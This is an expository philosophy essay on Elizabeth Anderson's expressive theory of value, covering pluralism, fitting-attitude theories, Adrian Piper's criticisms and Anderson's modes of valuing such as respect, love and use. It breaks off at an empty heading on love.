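# Elizabeth Anderson's Expressive Theory of Value: Respect, Love, Use and Other Ways of Valuing

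## The question of how things are valued, and the theories Anderson opposed

Elizabeth Anderson's expressive theory of value is an account, in moral philosophy, of what makes things good and what it takes to act rationally toward them. Anderson claims that goods differ in how people should value them as well as in how much. For example, someone who owns a good hammer can use it, lend it out, and replace it without regret when it breaks, but a good friend should not be kept only while useful and then replaced with a more useful one. This is not just because the friend is worth more, since even a very expensive hammer is still something to use, and even a friend one sees twice a year is not. On Anderson's account, people merit respect or love, works of art merit appreciation, and tools are for use. Acting rationally means expressing such attitudes adequately, which differs from producing as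 much value as possible.

### The book and its author

Anderson, born in 1959, has taught philosophy at the University of Michigan since 1987. She set out the theory in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), which grew from the doctoral thesis she finished at Harvard in 1987 under almost the same title. The thesis won a Harvard dissertation prize the following year, according to her curriculum vitae. John Rawls, the political philosopher who wrote *A Theory of Justice*, supervised it, as she mentions in Simon Cushing's interview *Elizabeth Anderson*. She told CJLPA, a journal of law, politics and art, that she began college studying economics and found she had problems with it at a very basic level.

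The book's stated aim is to explain and justify the pluralism of ordinary evaluative thought, and to work out its implications. Anderson means that people seldom find things simply good or bad. They find a subway station menacing and dumpy, or spacious and sleek. They find one friendship intimate and another merely convenient. Each word describes a particular way of being good or bad, and each of these ways merits its own response. Six chapters develop a theory that treats this variety as real. The other three apply it to the ethical limits of markets, commercial surrogate motherhood, and cost-benefit analysis, a method of judging a policy by adding up its gains and losses in money.

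That put her at odds with much of the work in economics and philosophy. Thomas Hurka recalls in *Value Theory* (2014) that theories of value in the late twentieth century tended to include only a few goods, a preference for which he sees no persuasive reason. Economists have tended to assess choices by what they contribute to a single good, often pleasure or the satisfaction of preferences, according to the summary of a University of Oxford lecture, *Plural Goods*. In *Making Sense of Value*, a review of Anderson's book for the journal *Ethics*, the philosopher Adrian Piper (1996) names cost-benefit analysis, rational desire theory and consequentialist moral theories among the book's targets. The last two need explaining, as do a few distinctions that all sides use.

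### States of affairs, and valuing things in themselves

When philosophers ask what is good, they often have states of affairs in mind. A state of affairs is a way things are or could be, and is usually named by a clause beginning with "that", such as "that the forest did not burn down" or "that the child is safe". The forest itself is a thing and the child is a person, so neither is a state of affairs.

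Chris Heathwood (2015), in *Monism and Pluralism about Value*, distinguishes the goodness of states of affairs from welfare, which is what is good or bad *for* someone. A person who says it is bad when the wicked are well off is making both kinds of judgment, that their prosperity is good for them and that it is a bad state of affairs.

Another distinction concerns means and ends. Having money is good only because money can get people other things. Heathwood, like most philosophers, calls this instrumental value and contrasts it with intrinsic value, the value something has in itself or as an end.

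Anderson draws a slightly different distinction, between intrinsic and extrinsic ways of valuing. To value something is to have a connected set of favourable attitudes toward it. A person values something intrinsically, or in itself, when she values it apart from valuing anything else. She values it extrinsically when her valuing it depends on her valuing some other thing. Things valued as means are valued extrinsically, but so are some things that aren't means. Anderson's example is an ugly, useless gift from a loved one. The gift has no value as a means, but its owner treasures it because she loves the giver.

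### Pleasure, preference and Moore's simple property

Hedonism is the view that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. As a theory of welfare, it implies that a person's life goes better for them the more pleasure, and the less pain, it contains. As a theory of states of affairs, it implies that the world as a whole is better the more pleasure, and the less pain, it contains. The view is at least as old as Plato's *Philebus*, which begins with Socrates contrasting the claim that the good for all living creatures is enjoyment with his own view that it is thought and knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* mentions hedonism's best-known modern defenders, Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick. Most philosophers who have written on the question, however, have thought that something besides pleasure is good in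 itself.

Hedonists can accept that friendship and knowledge are valuable, but only as far as they bring pleasure or prevent pain. Mill complicates this view because he thought that intellectual pleasures can outweigh any quantity of bodily pleasure. His readers still disagree about whether this leaves him with one ultimate good or two, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) explains.

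On the simplest preference-satisfaction theory, a person's life goes better just when she gets what she wants, whether or not it brings her the pleasure that hedonists value. A woman who wants the truth about her husband and gets it is in that respect better off on this theory, even if the truth makes her miserable. Many defenders of the view count only the desires a person would have if she were rational, or otherwise in ideal conditions for wanting things. Anderson calls this refined version "rational desire theory."

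Economists usually work with preferences. A preference ranks one option above another, and a person may state it or show it in what she chooses. A utility function represents her preferences by assigning each option a number, so that *u*(*x*) is greater than *u*(*y*) exactly when she prefers *x* to *y*. If she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the utilities of tea, coffee and water could be 3, 2 and 1, or 90, 2 and 1, since only the order matters. With a finite list of options, a utility function exists only if she can rank any two of them (ties are allowed) and her preferences never form a cycle.

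When choices involve risk, both the order of the utilities and the gaps between them reflect her preferences. Economists multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results to get the expected utility of a gamble. Suppose she can either have a cup of coffee for certain or flip a coin for tea or water. If tea, coffee and water have utilities of 3, 2 and 1, the coin flip has an expected utility of 2, the same as the coffee, so she should be indifferent between them. If the utilities are 90, 2 and 1, the coin flip has an expected utility of 45.5, so she should flip the coin.

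The word "utility" can mislead because it has more than one meaning. Bentham used it for a thing's tendency to produce happiness, whereas a modern utility function only records how a person ranks her options and makes no claim about what is good. To turn it into a theory of value, one has to add such a claim, for instance that a person is better off the higher up her own ranking she gets. Welfare economists often assume something like this, and Heathwood suggests they may do so because people think it makes welfare easier to measure.

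In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore denied that goodness could be pleasure, satisfied desire, or anything else that can be described without using the word "good". If someone proposes that "good" just means "conducive to pleasure", it still makes sense to ask whether what is conducive to pleasure is good. Moore thought the same kind of question would remain open for any other description. He concluded that goodness is a simple property, with no parts, that cannot be defined and that people know by intuition, not through the senses.

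Moore thought that many kinds of things have the property of goodness. Personal affection and the appreciation of beauty have the most of it, and even the mere existence of something beautiful has some. All of these are good in the same way, and comparing them means asking how much goodness each has. The sums need not be simple, because Moore allowed for "organic unities", combinations in which each part's contribution depends on what it is combined with. He was inclined to treat welfare in the same way, so that calling something *my* good just means that my having it is good.

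### One value or many

Monism about value is the view that there is only one ultimate value. Pluralists hold that there are several, and that none of them reduces to the others or to some further value. The disagreement is about the number of ultimate values, since almost everybody agrees that many different things are good. A hedonist thinks that holidays, hammers and friends are all good, but she is a monist because she explains the value of each by its contribution to pleasure.

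Moore is hard to classify as a monist or a pluralist. Heathwood lists him among the pluralists because Moore counts several things as basic goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry classes him as a monist at the foundations because, on his view, all these things are good through having the same single property. Both descriptions are accurate, since Heathwood's concerns which things are good and the entry's concerns what their goodness consists in.

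Anderson instead counts the attitudes involved in valuing. Monism, in the sense that matters most to her, is the view that all goods are the proper objects of a single attitude. She mentions desire, pleasure and admiring contemplation as candidates. These correspond to the three theories just described, which she argues against together in her sixth chapter, where she calls Moore's view "aesthetic monism". She therefore considers Moore a monist, however many goods he lists. Her own pluralism holds that it makes sense to value different goods in fundamentally different ways, including love, respect and admiration. She also holds that the standards by which people judge things good are irreducibly diverse, but she treats this as less basic, because she thinks people need many standards to make sense of their many kinds of response.

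Political philosophers also use "value pluralism" for a different position, about what a state may do to restrict people from living by their own values. They often have in mind a liberal state that leaves room for many ways of life. Some, including Isaiah Berlin, have based the case for such a state on the claim that values are plural. But a person can hold one position without the other. A hedonist, for example, might favour toleration because she expects people to be happier under it. Pluralism about values is also distinct from relativism, since someone can believe that there are many genuine values and that much of what people have valued is worthless.

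Consequentialism is a view about action and is also separable from monism. Consequentialists hold that the value of outcomes determines which act is right, and in the usual version the right act is the one with the best outcome. They need a theory of value to identify that outcome, and any of the three above will serve. Bentham's utilitarianism combines consequentialism with hedonism. A preference utilitarian ranks outcomes by how far they satisfy people's preferences, and Moore ranked them by how much goodness they contain. A consequentialist can also be a pluralist who recognizes several basic goods, provided she has some way to judge which outcomes are better overall.

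A consequentialist doesn't have to calculate constantly. Consequentialists commonly distinguish what makes an act right from how a person should decide what to do. Someone who always tries to bring about the best outcome may do worse at it than someone who simply looks after her friends. In that case, a consequentialist would advise looking after one's friends, but would still hold that this is the right way to live because of the value of its consequences.

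Showing that there are many values would therefore not refute consequentialism, which Anderson addresses separately. In her second chapter, she develops an alternative, an expressive theory of rational action, under which an action is rational if it adequately expresses attitudes that it makes sense to have.

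## Valuing as an attitude that can make sense or fail to

If acting rationally means expressing attitudes that it makes sense to have, Anderson needs to explain what these attitudes are and when they make sense. She starts with valuing, which is something people do, and uses it to explain what it is for a thing to be valuable.

### What valuing involves

Anderson holds that valuing a thing is made up of favourable attitudes, such as being inspired by it, attracted to it, pleased or awed by it, and concerned for it. A stray feeling of pleasure isn't enough, because someone who values a thing in a particular way has to meet standards for perception, emotion, deliberation, desire and conduct.

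Parents' love for their children combines perception, emotion, deliberation, desire and action. A mother at a crowded swimming pool picks out her son's voice among fifty others. She feels proud when he swims his first length and alarmed when he slips under. When an employer offers her a job in another city, she considers how moving would affect him, without first asking what his happiness would do for her. She wants him to do well, and if he gets into trouble in the water, she goes in after him.

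Piper uses the case of parents to argue that these responses must fit together. Parents who felt proud of their children's achievements, but only indifference or regret when the children were in danger, would not count as valuing them at all. They may just value having something to boast about. On Piper's reading, the concept of love determines which pattern of responses counts as love and provides a standard for judging how well a particular parent's responses match it.

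Desire is only one part of the pattern, so a theory that starts from desire alone leaves out most of what Anderson means by valuing. She doesn't define "attitude", but she describes it as an expressive state that is partly made up of norms that determine its proper objects. Piper recommends a narrow reading of "expressive state", on which an attitude is an emotional response, or a disposition to have one, that the person's perceptions and beliefs about the object help to cause. She prefers this reading because people learn to keep many of their thoughts and desires to themselves, and a state that never shows is hard to call expressive. Anderson goes further and ties valuing to shared social norms for showing it, which Piper thinks is too strong. The part about proper objects is easier to accept. The proper objects of fear, for instance, are dangerous things, so someone who is afraid of a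 moth has misjudged it.

### From valuing something to its being valuable

People value many things that aren't worth valuing, so a theory of value must do more than describe what people value. Schroeder (2008), in *Value and the Right Kind of Reason*, recalls that Mill's critics accused him of missing this by taking "desirable" to mean "able to be desired", when it means something closer to "ought to be desired". On Anderson's rational attitude theory, something is valuable if it makes sense for someone to value it. Piper considers this an improvement on Mill.

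Anderson adds that a valuable thing meets standards that it makes sense for someone to care about. For example, a stamp collector may prize a stamp because the printer got the colour wrong. Anderson would ask whether it could make sense for anyone to let that standard guide their responses to stamps. If it could, Anderson calls the standard authentic. It is important to the people for whom caring about it makes sense, and everyone else can ignore it.

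The "someone" in her formula matters, as her example of an ugly, useless bracelet from a friend shows. It makes sense for the owner to cherish the bracelet, but a stranger who found it in a drawer would have no reason to. Anderson says that if the friends became enemies, it would make sense for the owner to stop cherishing it. The bracelet would be as ugly and useless as before, but she would no longer value the person who gave it to her. If she went on cherishing it out of habit, her attitude would have lost its point. She might also keep it to remember the friendship, and nothing in the example implies that this would be a mistake.

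### What "makes sense" means

Piper distinguishes an interpretive and a prescriptive use of "makes sense" in Anderson's book. The interpretive use explains a feeling that is taken as given, as when Anderson writes that the cosiness of a bedroom makes sense of someone's feeling snug in it. One can also make sense of a jealous man's rage by learning what happened to him, and still think he shouldn't feel it. But when Anderson writes that it would make sense for the bracelet's owner to stop cherishing it, she is using the phrase prescriptively, to claim that there is good reason to stop. A justification has to meet a much higher standard in the prescriptive use, because the listener has to agree that the reasons are good, not just understand them.

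Anderson's explicit definition fits the prescriptive use. To judge that a valuation makes sense is to judge that people would endorse it from a hypothetical point of view, which they would reach by exchanging reasons for their valuations. Piper lists the norms that Anderson lays down for this exchange:

- The participants accept that there may always be a gap between their actual attitudes and rational ones.
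- They treat one another as having equal authority to criticize and make proposals.
- They exclude nobody who is competent to take part.
- They apply reasons consistently, to their own proposals as well as other people's.
- They aim for agreement or a common point of view.
- They agree to resolve their differences by working from reasons that all of them accept.
- They have ways to introduce new considerations as reasons, and to criticize what they currently take to be reasons.

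Anderson counts the process as objective if people who keep to these norms can reach agreement, or at least make progress. This objectivity is more modest than Moore's, since nobody has to detect a property of goodness by intuition. Anderson says that justification is possible only where the considerations participants accept overlap to some extent, but she thinks the overlap can be quite small. Shared intuitions would be enough, or else curiosity, trust and a willingness to try unfamiliar practices.

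In such an exchange, people are sometimes defending an ideal, a conception of the kind of person or community they aspire to be. Suppose a man spends his weekends helping to restore a derelict canal, and his sister thinks he is wasting his time. According to Anderson, to defend his ideal he must be able to tell a story that gives it a compelling point and shows what is limited or insensitive in the perspectives that reject it. He might say that he wants to live in a town that looks after what earlier generations built, and that his sister can't see why losing the canal would be sad because she only asks how much money it will make. She may be persuaded, or she may answer with an ideal of her own. They don't have to agree on how to spend their weekends, because Anderson allows that reason permits very different ways of expressing one's valuations when each makes adequate sense of them.

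Anderson thinks people also come to understand themselves by cultivating attitudes that make sense to them and acting on ideals that have survived criticism. She thinks someone who has an attitude she can't endorse should reform it. Piper objects that this would leave people unable to make sense of any fault they can neither endorse nor cure, and adds that most people can't even stick to a low-cholesterol diet. The objection seems right if Anderson means that the reform has to succeed before the person understands herself, but it is weaker if trying is enough.

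### The fitting-attitude family

Anderson's view belongs to the family of fitting-attitude theories, which explain value by the responses that things merit. On such a theory, a person is admirable because it is fitting to admire her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* places these theories between Moore's view, on which goodness is basic, and subjectivism, which explains goodness entirely by how people do respond, or would respond under conditions such as knowing all the facts. Like subjectivists, fitting-attitude theorists connect value to human responses, but they add that the object must merit the response.

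Theories that explain value in terms of appropriate attitudes differ in the notion of appropriateness they start from. Franz Brentano, an early proponent, wrote in 1889 of correct attitudes. A. C. Ewing treated fittingness as basic in the 1930s and 1940s, and later wrote of justified attitudes. Anderson appeals to rationality, and T. M. Scanlon, whose *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) revived interest in these theories, appeals to reasons.

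On Scanlon's "buck-passing" account, to call something valuable is to say that it has other properties that give people reasons to behave in certain ways toward it. McHugh and Way, in *Fittingness First*, give the example of a scientific discovery that sheds light on the causes of cancer. That fact is a reason to applaud the discovery. The discovery's being good isn't a further reason, because the reasons come from the properties that make it good. Scanlon also thinks that understanding a thing's value often involves knowing how to value it, which is very close to what Anderson had argued five years earlier.

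Scanlon says little about what a reason is, except that it counts in favour of something. Anderson does try to explain what makes an attitude rational, by appealing to the endorsement people would give it. Her view would turn into a kind of subjectivism if one could describe the whole exchange of reasons in psychological terms, without judging how people ought to reason. That looks difficult, because someone has to judge who is competent to take part and what counts as applying a reason consistently.

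She also differs from buck-passers over who must have the reason. McHugh and Way state the buck-passing account as requiring sufficient reason for *anyone* to value the thing, a requirement the bracelet would not meet. Other fitting-attitude theories make room for such cases. A shameful act calls for shame from the person who did it, or perhaps from those close to her, but not from everybody. Anderson's "someone" already allows for this, but it also means that a thing's being valuable doesn't imply that the rest of us have reason to value it.

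Some critics think that all these theories get the explanation backwards, and that it is fitting to value things because they are valuable. In an example inspired by Krister Bykvist, there are happy egrets but nobody ever exists who can value anything. The egrets' pleasure still seems good. A common reply is that it is fitting for *us* to value their pleasure, even though we don't live in their world. Anderson could say the same, since the point of view she appeals to is hypothetical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes a drawback of reversing the explanation. If admiration is fitting because its object is admirable, and love because its object is lovable, each of these qualities seems to need its own place among the basic facts, whereas a fitting-attitude theorist needs only one basic relation.

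### The demon and the cup of mud

In an example adapted from the philosopher Roger Crisp, an evil demon will kill you unless you value a cup of mud. The threat seems to give you an excellent reason to value the mud. If having such a reason were enough to make a thing valuable, the mud would be valuable, but it isn't. Philosophers call this the wrong-kind-of-reason problem, because the threat is a reason to value the mud but has no bearing on whether the mud is any good.

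The case is usually raised against theories like Scanlon's, but it is also a problem for Anderson's. In the everyday sense of "make sense", it would make perfect sense for you to value the mud, if you could. The norms of dialogue don't obviously help, because reasonable people who heard about the demon might well endorse your valuing the mud, and none of the seven norms requires them to ignore the threat.

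One reply is that the threat is not a reason to value the mud, only a reason to *want* to value it or to get yourself to value it. McHugh and Way compare it to an incentive for having a headache, which can give you a reason to want a headache without being a reason for the headache itself. But many philosophers find it obvious that the threat counts in favour of valuing the mud, so anyone who denies this needs to explain why it doesn't. A popular explanation is that a consideration can only be a reason for an attitude if you could have the attitude for that reason. Schroeder's example of Nate challenges this explanation. Nate loves successful surprise parties, and there is one for him next door. That seems to be a reason for him to want to go there, but he can't want to go for that reason, because if anyone tells him about the party, it will no longer be a surprise.

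Other philosophers accept that the threat is a reason and try to separate the right kind of reason from the wrong kind. Defining the right kind as reasons that make the object good would be circular, because the theory is supposed to explain goodness. Derek Parfit and others proposed that the right reasons come from facts about the object, and the wrong ones from facts about the state of having the attitude. But if the demon will kill you unless you admire *him*, his threat is a fact about the object of your admiration, and it doesn't make him admirable.

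McHugh and Way conclude that fitting-attitude theorists should stop explaining fit in terms of reasons and treat it as basic. A demon's threat may then give you a reason to value the mud even though the mud doesn't merit it. Schroeder agrees that some notion of fit must be immune to a demon's threats. Even people who reject fitting-attitude accounts of goodness find them compelling for "admirable" or "scary", and a demon could demand that you fear Mickey Mouse without making him scary. But Schroeder doubts that fit is basic, because it seems to depend on weighing reasons. If Mary is more steadfast than Claire and they are otherwise alike, it is fitting to admire Mary more, but if Claire has accomplished far more, it may be fitting to admire Claire more. He therefore thinks that philosophers still have to distinguish the right kind of reasons from the wrong kind.

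Schroeder suggests that the problem extends beyond attitudes and comes up wherever there is a standard of correctness. There are correct and incorrect ways to tie a knot, for example. If an eccentric millionaire offers you thousands of dollars to leave one rope lying on top of the other, that still isn't a correct way to tie them. The same goes for playing out a winning chess endgame or setting the table for a White House state dinner.

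This gives Anderson a promising answer, since she already holds that an attitude is partly made up of norms about its proper objects. Admiration would have its own standards, as knot-tying does, and the demon can't change them with a threat. She also writes that justifying an evaluative claim means giving reasons that make sense of particular attitudes toward the object. On a strict reading, the threat makes sense of your wanting to value the mud but not of your valuing it.

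The answer does rely less on the general test of endorsement and more on the norms that belong to each attitude. An attitude can meet its own norms and still fail the general test, as with jokes that are funny even though it is wrong to be amused by them. Schroeder mentions this example, crediting Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson. People exchanging reasons might refuse to endorse laughing at such a joke, but it would still be funny. To avoid calling it unfunny, Anderson would have to limit their question to whether the joke merits amusement, leaving aside whether anyone ought to be amused.

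### Whether the account is circular

Ewing explained goodness by the favourable emotional responses that good things merit. W. D. Ross objected in 1939 that people who have these responses already think of the object as good, which would make Ewing's explanation circular. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen later raised the same difficulty by asking what all favourable responses have in common. Protecting something is a favourable response to it and pondering it isn't, but it is hard to say why without mentioning that valuable things call for protection.

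Anderson's definition of valuing contains the word "favourable", so she faces the same request. She also writes that people who value a thing express their regard for its importance. If regarding something as important means thinking it valuable, then valuing presupposes the idea of value, and Ross could make his objection to her too.

Ewing replied that a person needs to have in mind only the features that make the thing good. The mother at the pool is thinking about her son and the deep water, and may not be thinking about goodness. This answers Ross, but it doesn't explain what makes a response favourable. David Wiggins and Christine Tappolet accept the circularity and argue that the account can still be informative. Their position is awkward for anyone who wants to explain value by responses, since the responses are then supposed to be understood without appeal to value. A third option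 is to look for an element common to all favourable responses, perhaps a motivational one, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this underexplored.

The remaining option is to explain only specific qualities, such as being admirable, lovable or delightful, and not goodness in general. This suits Anderson best, because she thinks people seldom find things simply good or bad. She would still have to describe each attitude without mentioning the quality it responds to. She has made a start with love, at least, since one can describe a parent's pride, alarm and readiness to rescue without the word "lovable".

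People's justifications of their values may also be circular, since they defend their attitudes by appealing to ideals and defend the ideals with reasons that draw on other things they value. But most arguments about values work like this, and the circularity does little harm as long as nobody has to justify everything at once. Piper asks a harder question, which is why a pluralist like Anderson should hold every other value to a single set of rational criteria when rationality is itself a value. Anderson could answer that her norms govern how people argue and leave open what they end up valuing. Still, giving people equal authority and excluding nobody competent are substantial commitments, and some people will not share them.

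### How much agreement justification needs

Piper imagines a man who is an outsider in three cultures, the one that raised him and the two in which he now lives and commutes. He has had to study all three to survive, and knows each better than its members do. They have rejected and punished him so consistently that he can hardly trust anyone, and he has no curiosity left for unfamiliar practices. So he lacks even the thin common ground Anderson asks for.

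His reasons also differ from other people's. He sees the isolation a way of life would bring as a reason to choose it, and the connection a relationship would bring as a reason to avoid it. He knows the accepted ways of raising new considerations with his neighbours, but believes that only something drastic, such as a theatrical display or an act of destruction, would get through to them. He is unwilling to do that, so he stays out of the discussion, and the people in it would not endorse his values.

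Piper argues that his values are still rational. He can explain why he prizes solitude and silence, and his reasons are well grounded in his experiences. He also makes sense of himself from a perspective that nobody else has, although Anderson claims that people can make sense of their own attitudes only from a point of view that lets others make sense of them too. Piper proposes that someone's values are rational if his experiences causally explain them, he can cite those values as reasons for what he does, and they are coherent, regardless of what any actual or hypothetical community thinks of them. She also thinks that societies need people like him in order to change, because someone has to be secure enough in unusual values to find the community's values lacking. In a later book, *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, she repeats the argument and warns that the alternative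 is values maintained by conformity and convention.

Piper's review appeared in a symposium on Anderson's book, alongside Nicholas Sturgeon's "Anderson on Reason and Value" and Anderson's answer to both critics, "Reasons, Attitudes, and Values". The reply to Piper below draws only on the book, and Anderson's own answer may differ.

Anderson's test is whether people *would* endorse the outsider's values after a proper exchange of reasons, so it doesn't matter much that his actual neighbours wouldn't. People wouldn't have to want solitude themselves, only to agree that it makes sense for someone with his past, much as a stranger can agree that the bracelet makes sense for its owner. Piper expects her readers to agree to something like this, since she writes that we would be "compelled to recognize the rational integrity of his perspective". If her readers can come to see this by hearing his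 reasons, perhaps a common point of view was available. This reply supports Anderson's claim about self-understanding less well. Piper's objection to that claim looks sound, because the outsider seems to understand himself perfectly well without taking part in any practice of justification.

The opposite worry is that Anderson's test lets in too much. A 1995 review of her book in the feminist philosophy journal *Hypatia* argues that her account of rationality can't rule out racism as neatly as she sometimes implies. Her norms do seem to exclude a racist who won't take criticism from the people he despises, because he is denying them equal authority. But it's easy to imagine racism that might pass the test. A society might deny some people an education and then declare them incompetent to take part. Or people might use only reasons that everyone accepts and still not notice a prejudice they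 share. The reviewer thinks the failure to rule out racism neatly has an advantage, since it allows the theory to account for racism's complexity.

Piper's conditions would be even less help against racism. A segregationist can explain his contempt by his upbringing, give it as his reason for how he votes, and be consistent about it. Piper accepts that values can be rational in her sense without being morally acceptable. But Anderson can't adopt that sense of "rational", because on her theory whatever it is rational to value is valuable, and racial purity would then count as valuable. She needs a stricter test that doesn't simply defer to whatever a community agrees on. The first of her norms helps, since it requires people to accept that their attitudes may always fall short of rational ones. So the outsider's neighbours could all agree about him and be wrong, and so could a society that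 agrees on its racism.

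## Respect, love, appreciation, consideration and use

An exchange of reasons can convince someone that a thing is worth valuing but leave her unsure how to value it. Suppose a woman inherits her uncle's dog, his band saw and a landscape he bought in the 1970s. All three are worth having, but it would be a mistake to treat the dog like the saw, even if she took very good care of the saw. Anderson would say that they call for different modes of valuing. A mode of valuing is a distinct kind of valuing, such as respect or love, with its own standards for what to notice, feel, think about and do.

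### Kant's price and dignity

Anderson approaches the modes of valuing through Immanuel Kant. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant wrote that in the kingdom of ends "everything has either a price, or a dignity". The kingdom of ends is an ideal community of rational beings who live under moral laws they give themselves. An equivalent can replace something that has a price, but nothing can replace something that has dignity. Mere things have a price, and people may use them, while persons have dignity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on respect, Kant thought that only persons and the moral law they make for themselves are fitting objects of the morally most important kind of respect.

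Kant divided price into two kinds. Skill and diligence at work have a market price, because they serve general human needs. Wit and a lively imagination have what he called a fancy price, because people enjoy them without needing them. Anything with either kind of price can be replaced by an equivalent.

Anderson keeps Kant's idea that goods can differ in kind because people should treat them in different ways, but she thinks his two ways, respect and use, are too few. A father who tells his daughter the truth, keeps his promises to her and knocks before entering her room respects her, but if he does nothing more, he treats her much as he should treat a lodger. Paintings don't fit Kant's scheme well either. Because a painting isn't a person, under the scheme it has at most what Kant calls a "fancy price", so a vandal who burned a Vermeer could in principle make up for it by supplying another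 picture that people enjoyed as much.

Animals are even harder to place. Korsgaard, in *On the Value of People and Animals*, quotes Kant's passage and points out that many other animals can suffer, have some sense of self and care for those around them. Kant traced moral standing to rational capacities, such as recognizing a reason as a reason. Garthoff, in *Meriting Concern and Meriting Respect*, observes that this makes Kant's theory good at distinguishing persons from other animals but apparently unsuited to explaining what people owe those animals. Some Kantians have tried to repair the theory. *A direct Kantian duty to animals* proposes that animal welfare lacks dignity but that people must still adopt it as an end, and may weigh it by consequences in a way that Kantians reject between persons. If that is right, a dog has neither a mere price nor a dignity, and people need a third way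 to value it.

### The five modes

Anderson defined respect and consideration in "Is Women's Labor a Commodity?" (1990), an article on commercial surrogacy whose title she reused for a chapter of the book. To respect a person is to treat her according to principles that she rationally accepts and that protect her autonomy and rational interests. Papageorgiou's *Is Surrogacy a Special Kind of Labour That Should Not Be Treated* summarizes Anderson's definition of consideration as responding sensitively to a person and to her emotional relations with others, without manipulating or belittling the feelings involved.

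A surgeon respects her patient when she explains the risks of an operation and waits for his consent. If she does this in front of his frightened children when she could have waited for them to leave, she is inconsiderate, although she hasn't deceived or forced anyone. Anderson defines consideration as something shown to persons, but its standards concern feelings and attachments, which dogs also have, so it can extend to animals more easily than respect can.

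Anderson mentions romantic, parental and fraternal love. The 1990 article, as Joseph (2002) summarizes it in *Reproduction*, describes parental love as an unconditional commitment to give one's child care, affection and guidance. Parents hold their rights over the child in trust and must exercise them for the child's sake. In the book, Anderson adds that parents can love an infant whether or not the infant has any valuable qualities. They may rave about Melissa having her father's eyes, but they don't think such eyes merit anyone's raving, and they would have found something else to adore if she had looked like her uncle. Admiration does depend on valuable qualities, since people don't admire a musician who lacks dedication and skill.

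Love is an awkward case for a fitting-attitude theory, because Anderson says that parental love can be appropriate even if the infant doesn't merit it by meeting any prior standard. She therefore defines a good broadly as anything that people appropriately value, and narrowly as something whose qualities meet standards they are right to set. A newborn is a good in at least the broad sense, which Anderson treats as the basic one.

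Anderson's example of appreciation is a connoisseur, who is supposed to develop a sense for the subtle qualities of paintings and sculptures and to be appalled when someone damages a great work. Use is the simplest mode of valuing. Someone who merely uses a thing subordinates it to her own ends and ignores any value it has in itself.

Anderson also ranks some of the modes. *Markets and Morals* (2014), a blog post on surrogacy, quotes her as writing that people value things in "qualitatively higher and lower ways", and that loving or respecting someone is higher than merely using her. By degrading something, Anderson means treating it according to a lower mode than is proper to it. She ranks kinds of treatment, so a man who pays a fortune for a slave still values the slave in a lower way than a stranger does who holds a door open for him.

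| Mode | Fitting toward | What it involves in thought and conduct | What it rules out | Would a substitute of equal quality do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | Persons, who can act on principles | Acting on principles the person can rationally accept; protecting her autonomy | Deceiving, coercing or merely using her | No. Respecting a second person does nothing for the first |
| Love | Particular people, and perhaps animals, to whom one is suitably related | Noticing their needs and acting for their sake | Treating them as a means to personal advantage | No, even if the newcomer is more charming |
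| Appreciation | Works of art, natural beauty and other things with fine qualities | Learning to notice those qualities; preserving the things that have them | Damage and neglect | Sometimes. Another copy of a novel will do, but a copy of a Vermeer may not |
| Consideration | Beings with feelings and attachments | Responding to those feelings sensitively | Manipulating or belittling them | No. Comforting one patient doesn't comfort another |
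| Use | Tools, materials and most things people buy | Working out how well the thing serves one's ends | Very little, apart from waste | Yes |

Anderson doesn't apply the substitute test to every mode, so several answers in the last column are inferences from her definitions. The test also bears on her description of respect as a way of valuing, to which Stith would presumably object. In *The Priority of Respect*, Stith (2004) argues that persons call for treatment as irreplaceable individuals, and that it is improper to speak of their "value" because the word groups them with things people can destroy and replace. But the owner of the bracelet in the previous section values it and wouldn't accept an identical one from a shop. Stith's worry therefore doesn't seem to apply to valuing in general, though it does apply to use and to theories on which valuing a thing means assigning it an amount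 of value.

The list could be longer, since Anderson also mentions admiration, honour, affection and awe. Some of these overlap. In the chapter *The Problem of Moral Justification*, Piper points out that honouring someone may include respect, admiration, esteem and perhaps affection. Anderson's theory requires several modes, none of which is a stronger or weaker version of another, but it doesn't require exactly five.

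### Using a thing and valuing it extrinsically

Using a thing is different from valuing it extrinsically, though the two are easy to confuse because hammers are an example of both. Extrinsic valuing concerns *why* someone values a thing, and use concerns how she treats it. The owner of the bracelet values it extrinsically but doesn't use it for anything. A soldier who salutes a flag for his country's sake honours it extrinsically. A violinist uses her violin every day, although she may also appreciate its tone and workmanship for themselves.

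Someone who values a thing extrinsically may or may not accept a replacement for it. A carpenter who breaks a hammer will be content with another that is as good. A soldier may accept a new flag when the old one wears out, but he may refuse to part with the flag his regiment carried in battle. Anderson needs to distinguish these cases because otherwise a theory of value would have only two categories, ends and means, and everything people treasure for someone else's sake would be classed as a means.

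### Two kinds of respect

People sometimes say that everyone deserves respect and sometimes that respect has to be earned. Stephen Darwall argued in "Two Kinds of Respect" (1977) that these claims are about different attitudes. Recognition respect means giving some fact its proper weight when deciding what to do. For persons, that fact is simply that they are persons. Appraisal respect is a favourable judgment of someone's character, or of how she conducts herself in some pursuit. If a man's business partner embezzles money, he may lose all appraisal respect for her, but he still owes her recognition respect and shouldn't forge evidence to get her convicted.

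Darwall thought that appraisal respect concerns more than skill. Other players may not respect a brilliant tennis player who heckles her opponents and disputes every close call, even if they admire her backhand. Appraisal respect comes in degrees and can reasonably vary from person to person, while everyone has an equal claim to recognition respect as a person. Pelser (2023) similarly distinguishes equal respect for human dignity from comparative respect for excellence, and thinks that a person with the virtue of respect has both.

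Anderson's definition of respect fits recognition respect for persons, though not perfectly, and her remarks about admiration are closer to appraisal respect. Recognition respect concerns how one deliberates, and Darwall allows that a boxer can have it for his opponent's left hook without valuing the punch. Anderson counts respect as a way of valuing, so for her it also shapes emotion. A tax inspector might follow every rule protecting the people she deals with but feel nothing when a colleague cheats one of them. Her respect may be complete on Darwall's account, but Anderson would probably say that something is missing, because someone who values people should mind when others wrong them.

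### What love responds to

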